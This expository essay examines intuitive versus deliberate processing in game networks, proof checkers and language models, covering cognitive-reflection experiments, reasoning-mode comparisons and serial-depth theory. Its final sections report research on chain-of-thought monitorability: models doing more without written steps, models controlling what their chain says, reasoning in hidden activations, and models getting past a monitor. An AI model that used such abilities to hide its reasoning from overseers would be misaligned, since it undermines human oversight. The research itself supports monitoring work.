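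A network may look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the final stage of Leela's network to its earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen at each layer. The study collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the last layer did not. The 2024 tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network replaced the right move with a quiet one in 68.3%.

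The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. When they altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles but failed some puzzles it had previously solved. Leela's external search can also correct the mistake. When the researchers ran the search used in training, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average.

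Leela's decisions can involve look-ahead inside the network, a preference that overrides it, and an external search that overrides the preference. This matters for explanation because the internal calculation can be correct and influence the output without determining it. Someone who found this calculation and concluded that it determined the network's move would be wrong about thousands of puzzles.

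A network can learn to look ahead without learning from a search, as Leela's did. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in a network that learnt by trial and error, with no planner to imitate. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The researchers used probes to find the plans in the network's activations, and changing a plan changed the network's behaviour. The network also did better with extra computing time, as one would expect of a planner.

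Language models show a more limited form of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take account of the word "accountant" before writing it. In the version with 14 billion parameters (weights), they found internal features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely, and switching these off made the model worse at such sentences. Smaller versions often wrote "a", but strengthening the same kind of feature helped them. They found little evidence, however, that the models planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

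Models of similar size can also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering the activations of Gemma2 9B at the line break could change the rhyme of the next line, but this did not work in Llama 3.1 8B. The part of a system that "guesses" may therefore do some planning, and how much depends on the model and the task.

### When the other part is a checker

Some designers deliberately separate the two kinds of processing, in what they call *neurosymbolic* systems. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) describe one in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. They built it for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. The system uses what they call System 1 intuitions to guide its search for a short program that carries out the rule. This makes the process easier to interpret,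 but the system solved only 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for that language model, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. Solving such puzzles evidently doesn't require a built-in division between the two kinds of processing.

A separate part is more useful when it can prove that an answer is correct. In Google DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry, a language model proposes extra points to add to a diagram, and a deduction program uses fixed rules to derive what follows. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the deduction program gets stuck, the model might propose M, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABM and ACM then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

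The intuitive step here, the model's choice of M, affects whether the system finds a proof but not whether the proof is valid, so nobody has to trust it. A useless point would have wasted time, but it could not have led the deduction program to a false conclusion. In Turing's ordinal logics, by contrast, the result is only as reliable as the intuitive step.

Lean extends this to mathematics in general. It is a language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A language model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows by the permitted rules. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can use the error message to try again. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with the methods of AlphaZero. A network proposes steps, a search explores them, and successful proofs become training data. AlphaZero's chess search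 relies on its network's estimates of positions, but Lean checks a finished proof without using the network.

Calculators and programming languages can also take over part of the work, but they guarantee different things.

| Separate part | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Game search | The lines of play it examines are legal | Whether the network's values are right |
| Geometry deduction program | The conclusion follows from the premises it received | Whether those premises match the original problem |
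| Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms and stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what the user intended |
| Calculator | The arithmetic is right | Whether it was the right calculation, with the right numbers |
| Running code on tests | The program gave the expected outputs on those tests | What it does with other inputs |

All of these guarantees assume that the checking software works. A question and its formal version can also differ in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. If a model translates a question about a bank balance into natural numbers, it may produce a valid proof that the account can never be overdrawn.

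A valid proof also doesn't explain why the model produced it. If the system only outputs proofs that Lean has accepted, Lean's check partly explains why the user sees this one. But many theorems have several valid proofs, and Lean would have accepted any of them. The model produced this one rather than another, perhaps because its training data included a similar proof.

A proof covers only the property it states. Suppose a hospital asks a model to write a program that assigns beds, and the model supplies a Lean proof that the program never gives one bed to two patients. The hospital can rely on that property without knowing how the model found the proof. But the proof would still be valid if the program always put the oldest patients last, and it would not explain why the model had ordered them that way.

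## Whether language models show the human signs of two ways of thinking

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model usually has no separate search or checker that an experimenter can switch off. Researchers can still study its behaviour by giving it puzzles that psychologists designed for people, or by comparing its answers with and without a chain of thought.

### The cognitive reflection test

The bat-and-ball puzzle is one of three questions in the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, and together they cost 2x + 1. The total is $1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer, 10 cents, comes from subtracting $1 from $1.10. This is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

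Another question is how long a patch of lily pads takes to cover half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. The last question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5.

Psychologists treat the tempting answer as a sign of intuition because most people who get the puzzle wrong give the same answer, 10 cents. People who set up the equation and made a slip would give many different wrong answers. A few seconds of checking would also have ruled out 10 cents.

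A right answer is harder to interpret, because many people think of it first, and others reflect and still get the puzzle wrong. Scores also depend on skill with numbers and on general cognitive ability, so some psychologists doubt that the test measures reflection at all. Another problem is that an estimated 44% to 51% of research participants have seen the test before.

### From tempting errors to right answers

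In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave puzzles of this kind to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They used 150 new puzzles, 50 of each type, because the originals were probably in the models' training data.

The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting, such as "a lot". Larger models understood the puzzles better and gave the tempting answer more often. This trend changed abruptly with ChatGPT. The remaining answers in each row below were wrong in some other way.

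| Who answered | Right | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give only the shortest answer | 88% | 10% |

When told to use algebra, GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote a chain of thought every time. It then gave the tempting wrong answer much less often, but 43% of its answers were wrong in other ways, compared with 15% before. ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out steps without being told to, but it solved most of the puzzles even when the researchers prevented this, so we can't conclude from its right answers that it needed written reasoning.

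Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT models had something like a well-trained intuition. To see whether examples alone could produce one, they showed GPT-3-davinci-003 solved puzzles before each new one. Two examples raised its accuracy on the widget type from 2% to 92%. Accuracy on the bat-and-ball type rose more slowly, from 0% to 78% after thirty examples. The right answer to a bat-and-ball puzzle is always half the tempting one, so a model could learn to halve that answer without doing anything like solving the equation.

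The same shift occurred with 50 *semantic illusions*, questions that contain a hidden false assumption. A well-known one asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption in 72% of the questions, even though a follow-up question showed it had the relevant knowledge. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly. These questions vary much more than the number puzzles, so a memorised template is less likely to explain the improvement.

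Other tests of bias produced fewer human-like errors. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the models' wrong answers differed from the ones people typically give. Answers with a human-like bias were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up only 21.7% of the total.

### Switching the written reasoning on and off

All of these models are now old. Many newer ones have a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off, or controls its length, so researchers can vary the amount of written reasoning without changing the weights. This is the nearest equivalent to putting a person under time pressure.

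The length of the chain is also a rough measure of effort, as pupil dilation is in people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote with the time people took on the same problems, which involved finding the best explanation for something. Longer problems take people more time anyway, but the two measures correlated even after correcting for length. Problems that are hard for people thus tend to be hard for these models too. But a single process that runs longer on harder problems would produce the same correlation, so this result isn't evidence of two kinds of thinking.

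A more direct test is whether written reasoning weakens influences that supposedly work through intuition. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this with *nudges*, which change how a website presents options without removing any. They ran 3,600 shopping agents, programs in which a language model reads a web page and clicks on it. The agents used six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half of them with reasoning off and half with it set to high. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices.

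Some agents found one product, the target, already selected. The researchers expected this default to work automatically and reasoning to weaken it. Other agents saw a label saying that the target had the highest customer satisfaction in its category, which the researchers expected to work better the more an agent reasoned. With neither the default nor the label, agents chose the target about 50% of the time, because the researchers had balanced which product was the target. With the default, they chose it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with reasoning. With the label, they chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with reasoning.

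Both changes went in the predicted direction, the kind of pattern dual-process theorists look for, but they mostly occurred in different models. Reasoning weakened the effect of the default mainly in the larger models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of choices that followed the default fell from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had any effect. Reasoning strengthened the effect of the label mainly in the smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, where the share that followed the label rose from 91% to 99%. The average of the six models therefore shows the pattern more clearly than any single model does. Following the label also may not be a bias, since customer satisfaction is a decent reason to choose between two cartons of milk when little else distinguishes them.

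### When longer reasoning does worse

More reasoning can make a language model less accurate on difficult problems, which one might not expect if a chain of thought worked like careful deliberation. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The hardest of their three benchmarks, HiToM, has stories in which characters move objects and sometimes deceive each other. Its questions go up to four levels deep, such as where Ethan thinks Olivia thinks Jayden thinks Emma thinks the pumpkin is. OpenAI's o3 answered 83.8% of HiToM questions correctly at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest.

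The cleanest comparison uses two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench (many kinds of mental state) | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

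Turning reasoning on also changes which questions a model solves. On the fourth-level questions in HiToM, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it.

Gong and colleagues think that long reasoning on such questions often replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one. They also noticed that models with reasoning on tended to look for arguments for the listed answers. When they removed the list of answers from HiToM, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on and fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with it off.

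A limit on output length may explain part of this. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Most of the errors that another model, DeepSeek-R1, made on HiToM occurred at that length, so some of those reasoning chains may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. This would also help explain why Qwen3-8B reached 70.6%, better than with either normal setting, when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

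### Stereotypes and associations

In psychology, *explicit* bias is what people report about their own attitudes, while *implicit* bias shows up indirectly, for instance in how quickly they pair "doctor" with "man". Dual-process theorists usually attribute implicit bias to fast, associative thinking. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a chain of thought reduces implicit bias in models. In one task, the model assigns either "Ben" or "Julia" to each word in a mixed list of career and family words. It scores 1 if every career word goes to Ben and every family word to Julia, −1 for the reverse, and around 0 if there is no pattern. They tested fifteen such stereotypes 50 times each.

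| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the drop. Claude's result is stronger evidence because only the setting changed.

A second experiment makes it less likely that even Claude's result shows deliberation overruling intuition. It used words such as "cause", which is neutral but usually appears near bad things like damage and illness. People rate these words as neutral but still associate them with good or bad things on implicit tests. If a chain of thought generally made models rely less on associations, it should have weakened these too, but Apsel and Jones found no such weakening. Perhaps developers have trained some models to avoid stereotypes,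 and writing about the task makes that training more likely to take effect.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, looked for a division between the two systems in how people and models connect words. Starting from about 12,000 words, they built three networks for people and three for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each set, one network links words by free association ("doctor" and "hospital"), another links each word to those in its definition, and the third links words by category ("doctor" and "physician"). They used the free association network to stand in for System 1 and the other two for System 2.

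The three human networks were so different that merging any two lost information about their structure, but in both models the association and category networks could be merged with little loss. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, the models were likely to answer with something like "table". Gender stereotypes were weaker in people's definitions and categories than in their associations, while neither model had a consistent pattern.

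However, the human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database of English. The differences between the human networks may therefore partly reflect how ordinary people differ from a dictionary. Each model produced all three kinds of data in response to prompts.

### Could the models just remember the answers?

The bat-and-ball puzzle is widely available online, usually with its solution, so a model's right answer may come from its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) shows that this worry applies to other tests too. When the researchers paraphrased questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, or referred to their subject indirectly, most of the six models they tested became less accurate. On law and ethics questions, accuracy was on average 20 percentage points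 lower for the indirect version than for the original.

New items for the cognitive reflection test help, but changing the numbers in published items is not enough. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires a new item to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right answer that reflection can reach. The item must also differ substantively from published ones, because a model may otherwise solve it with a trick learned for that type of puzzle, as GPT-3-davinci-003 may have done after thirty examples.

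A matched control can expose such a trick. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1. The ball then costs 10 cents, so a model that answers 5 cents has probably responded to the problem's resemblance to the famous puzzle. Halimeh and colleagues took a similar precaution when they checked that high reasoning improved letter counting. They included made-up words, whose letter counts a model could not have memorised, and most of the improvement was on those words.

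Comparing two settings of one model avoids part of the memorisation problem, because the same memorised material is available in both. Memorisation alone can't explain a difference between their answers, though it might still explain why some answers are the same.

A quick answer that a model recalls may still be intuition. Simon thought intuition was recognition, and a model that outputs "5 cents" because its training data contained similar puzzles has reached the answer without explicit steps. Recall is a problem, though, because success on a familiar puzzle is poor evidence of how the model will do on an unfamiliar one.

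### Two behaviours from one mechanism

A model that behaves differently with reasoning on and off may still have only one mechanism. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes how a single process of predicting what comes next could produce both intuitive and deliberate responses in people. Well-learned responses need only a short continuation, while others need a long chain that time pressure or distraction would interrupt. The theory also accounts for the conflict people often feel when they give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem. If "10 cents" and "5 cents" are about equally probable continuations, the process is uncertain between them, so the explanation doesn't require a second system that detects the conflict.

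Turning off a model's chain of thought is also a cruder intervention than distracting a person. It removes both the text that later forward passes would have used and the computation that went into writing it. Almost any system would behave differently without them, whether it had one mechanism or two.

The difference still matters in practice. Someone who measured Claude Opus 4.1's stereotypes with reasoning on would badly underestimate them for a product that runs with reasoning off. They also can't assume that reasoning has the same effect in another model, since it barely changed Gemini's score.

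Models differ widely in how much they reason when reasoning is turned on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral dilemmas, using a light reasoning setting for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote 2,639. Turning reasoning on changed 1% to 9% of a model's yes-or-no verdicts and 9% to 19% of the ethical theories it named as its basis. Some of this is probably noise, because repeating the dilemmas without changing the setting also changed the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 and the theory on 4 to 22.

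## One pass through the network and a written chain of steps

Switching off a model's chain of thought removes computing steps as well as text. It reduces the model's *serial depth*, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. If reasoning and intuition differ in serial depth, there should be problems that a model can solve by writing out steps but not in one forward pass, because a single pass has too few serial steps.

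Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer processes every token of the text at the same time. What a layer computes for a token depends only on what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. A network with 64 layers therefore goes through 64 rounds of processing in a forward pass however long the question is, though a longer question requires more computation in each round.

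Writing a token gets around this limit, because the next pass starts again from the first layer with that token in its input. A chain of 1,000 tokens allows a calculation up to 64,000 rounds. Only the token passes from the last layer back to the first, so the model has to put whatever it will need into words.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone makes six swaps, and a model has to output the ball's final position. If the model can write out intermediate steps, it can record the ball's position after each swap.

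| Positions swapped | 2 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 1 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is now in | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so each pass computes just one easy step. The same method works for a list of any length that fits in the model's input.

A model that has to answer immediately gets all six swaps at once. Whether the third swap moves the ball depends on where the first two left it. The model could follow the ball through one swap per layer, but a 64-layer network would then run out of layers after about 64 swaps.

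The network could do this faster by combining swaps, because two consecutive swaps can be merged into a single rearrangement of the five positions without knowing where the ball is. In one round, it could combine the first and second swaps, the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth, and then combine the results in the same way. Six swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

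A 64-layer network using this method could in principle follow far more swaps than anyone would ever give it. If a real model fails at twenty swaps without writing out its steps, it probably fails because training never led it to such a method, not because it ran out of layers.

### What the theory proves

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a very shallow kind of circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. The circuit consists of AND, OR, NOT and "majority" gates. A majority gate checks whether most of its inputs are on. A gate can take any number of inputs, and the circuit can get wider as the transformer's input gets longer, but the longest path through the circuit has a fixed length. The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.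 In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, showed that a transformer can solve problems that no single pass can if it writes enough intermediate tokens.

Tracking rearrangements of five objects is a standard example of such a problem. A shallow circuit can track four or fewer objects through a list of rearrangements of any length. Computer scientists believe that five objects are too many for such a circuit, though nobody has proved this for circuits with majority gates.

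These results concern a fixed-size network whose input grows without limit. They also show only that a suitable transformer exists, and training might never produce it. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask what follows for an already trained transformer, whatever the training method. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach on it, and prove three theorems.

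When someone replaces a model's chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as a row of dots, only a fixed number of the model's passes contribute to the answer. The computation then amounts to a shallow circuit, so the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for such circuits. If a model is right 90% of the time with its chain and the ceiling is 60%, replacing the chain must lower its accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. Extra dots don't help because they make the computation wider but not deeper.

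The second theorem limits how closely a shallow circuit can imitate the model's chains. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the circuit's chains and the model's must be at least as large as the model's lead over the ceiling. In the same example, the difference would be at least 0.3. A chain that lifts a model above the ceiling must therefore contain steps that build on earlier steps.

According to the third theorem, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, because the model needs only one more pass to give its answer.

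None of this requires the chain to be truthful, or even readable to people. A model could write "teapot" for position 5 and "spoon" for position 4, and the list would work just as well.

### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues tested the theorems on small transformers they trained themselves. The task was a stricter form of the cups problem. Each item in the list is a rearrangement of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model has to name the overall result. There are 60 possible answers, and accuracy on long lists can barely exceed the 1.67% expected from guessing.

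Networks that had learnt to write the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Other networks, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, scored 71% to 80% with their chains, depending on the method, and no better than about 2% without them.

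The researchers also tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They presented the problem as an object with 60 possible orientations and a list of rotations. Qwen3-32B named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. No Qwen3 model in the test exceeded 3% when its chain of steps was replaced with filler or left out.

This is weak evidence for a limit on depth, although He and colleagues count it as a confirmation of the theory. The models did equally badly without a chain on two similar tasks that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly. One is no harder than adding up the turns of a dial with 60 marks. A far shallower network could also handle four rotations, since the researchers' own two-layer transformers could follow about eight rearrangements in a single pass. Evidently, training hadn't taught the open-weight models to do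 this kind of task without writing out the steps.

The ceiling is unknown for ordinary mathematics problems, so experiments on them can't test the theorems either. They do show how much current models depend on their written chains. When filler replaced their reasoning, four open-weight models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With filler, they still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points.

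Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and test. Once the chain exists, the model apparently needs only to find the sentence with the answer. Keeping the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024 gave accuracies of 13%, 33% and 60%. Accuracy rose roughly in step with how often the kept part contained the answer, which was for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems.

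### Short answers on ordinary tests

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought on five widely used tests, using three older models that don't reason unless told to. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH contains harder problems. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. These are the results for two of the models.

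| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B, direct | Qwen-2.5-7B, with chain | Qwen-2.5-32B, direct | Qwen-2.5-32B, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% | 91.1% | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% | 84.3% | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% | 78.7% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 45.7% | 62.2% | 85.4% |

The chain made a very large difference in mathematics and almost none on the knowledge tests. Kurtulush also found that, within a test, direct answers were less accurate on problems that needed more successive steps, while accuracy with a chain stayed about the same. We would expect this if written steps make up for a shortage of serial depth.

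But the direct answers took more than one pass. As Kurtulush points out, a model that writes m tokens makes m passes. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. Thirty-two tokens leave little room for working, but a program of 256 tokens can contain plenty of intermediate steps, so the HumanEval results are weak evidence of what one pass can do. Direct answers may also have scored high on the knowledge tests partly because the models had seen the questions in training.

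Kurtulush took the idea for the study from another theorem about the limits of a single pass, and calculated how long a prompt would have to be before that theorem guaranteed failure. For the smaller Qwen model, the length is about 10^(10^34) tokens, whereas the test questions had a few hundred or a few thousand. The theorem describes a real property of the architecture, but it can't explain why a 28-layer network gets a four-step arithmetic problem wrong.

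A chain of thought can also help, independently of depth, by breaking an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has only learnt to add, to multiply single digits and to multiply by 10. It has never seen 7 × 26, but with a chain it can work out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182, all of which are familiar kinds of question. Much of the text that language models learn from works through arithmetic step by step, so this could account for a good part of the gain on GSM8K.

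Zhang and colleagues also describe how an early mistake in the chain changes the later questions. Depending on the task, the effect of the mistake can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. If each step doubles a number, for instance, an initial error of 1 becomes 1,024 after ten steps. In the cups problem, a wrong position leads to another wrong position, but the error never gets bigger.

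### OpenAI's measurements of newer models

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones do much more without writing out their steps. OpenAI published the broadest study of this, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), on 10 November 2026. It covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

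The researchers wanted to know what makes a model's chain of thought more or less useful to someone monitoring it. As proxies, they measured how capable the model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain contains.

The first proxy is the one that bears on serial depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes how OpenAI related this proxy to how well the model had learnt to predict text, and expressed it as a time horizon. A time horizon is usually how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Here the model must complete them without a chain of thought.

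Two things raised this ability. One was a lower *perplexity* in the base model, which is the network after it has learned to predict text and before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts this logarithm at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

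Predicting a token sometimes requires several steps of reasoning. For example, to predict the last number in a calculation whose steps aren't shown, a network has to do the calculation in one pass. Better prediction can therefore involve better reasoning without a written chain of steps, though improvements in perplexity may also have other sources.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. On that reading, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages of training and longer written reasoning, and the single pass has only recently started to catch up. But perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that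 the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact.

A change of architecture also raised ability without a chain. OpenAI's summary mentions only "some architectural changes", but outside observers have discussed one called *recurrent depth* at length. A network with recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers more than once before it writes a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI introduced this with GPT-6 Astra, and explains that a network with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory.

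Understanding AI also quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a written chain of steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable solved 20% of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would solve about 68%. This is a very large difference between two models released within days of each other.

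It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the loops. Pachocki wrote in September that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a co-author of the November study, attributed the change in Astra to greater intelligence, not architecture. The study lists both causes. A network can do more in one pass if it has more rounds or uses the same rounds better, and both may well be true of Astra.

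### Control over the chain

The second proxy, which OpenAI calls controllability, is how well a model can change its chain of thought when told to. In a March 2026 study, researchers from three universities and OpenAI told models, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models followed such instructions less than 10% of the time, although they were much better at following similar instructions in their final answers. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the term "XOR", it wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the term, then used it four more times.

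Astra is much better at changing its reasoning as instructed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. The March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced it by more than a factor of ten over the course of training. Both results may be right, since the studies examined different models and different training. But after the November result, we can't assume that reinforcement learning keeps a model from controlling its chain.

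OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, with good reason. A model that could solve a problem without writing anything may still write out its steps, where an observer can read them. And a model that can reword its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their chains were no better at getting past a monitor. The researchers still conclude from the two proxies together that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains.

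For the question of serial depth, a model's ability without a chain matters much more than its control over the chain. Control shows only that the model can do the same work while writing different words, which He and colleagues' theorems already allow.

### Moving the steps out of the text

Developers can also train a model to do without written steps. One method is *distillation*, in which a model learns to give directly the answers that another model, or an earlier version of itself, reached through a chain of thought. AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its own search in a similar way. Yuntian Deng and colleagues distilled written reasoning in 2023, and in 2024 they described how a model can internalise its chain of thought step by step.

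He and colleagues trained some of their small transformers to track the five objects without a chain, and gave them the correct running result at every position in the list during training. These networks learnt to follow a list in a single pass, up to a point that depended on how many layers they had.

| Layers | Items followed correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

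Each doubling of the number of layers made the longest list the networks could track almost four times as long. They failed on any list longer than that. This limit applies to any model that answers in one pass without a written chain, including a distilled model and Jev, a recent commercial model designed to return a probability for each possible answer. On tasks such as sorting messages into categories, where one pass is probably enough, a written chain would only add computation.

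Another approach keeps the extra steps but doesn't write them down. In 2025 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to *reason in activations*. At the end of a pass, the program feeds a list of the network's internal numbers straight into the next pass instead of choosing a token. In the cups problem, that list might hold the positions of all five cups, whereas a token can record that the ball is in position 4. Other researchers, and OpenAI with Astra, run the same layers repeatedly within a pass.

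Unlike filler tokens, these methods add serial depth, but He and colleagues show that a model with a fixed number of hidden steps remains under the ceiling. They also show that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial task into a few tokens or a few hidden steps. To get past the ceiling, the number of steps has to grow with the length of the problem, whether or not anyone can read them.

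Astra is the strongest evidence of what looped layers can do in a deployed model. According to Understanding AI, it can often answer fairly easy problems directly but still needs a chain of thought for harder ones, and the chain is shorter than in earlier models. Developers can also use a smaller model with a longer chain. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which such a model sometimes matched a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

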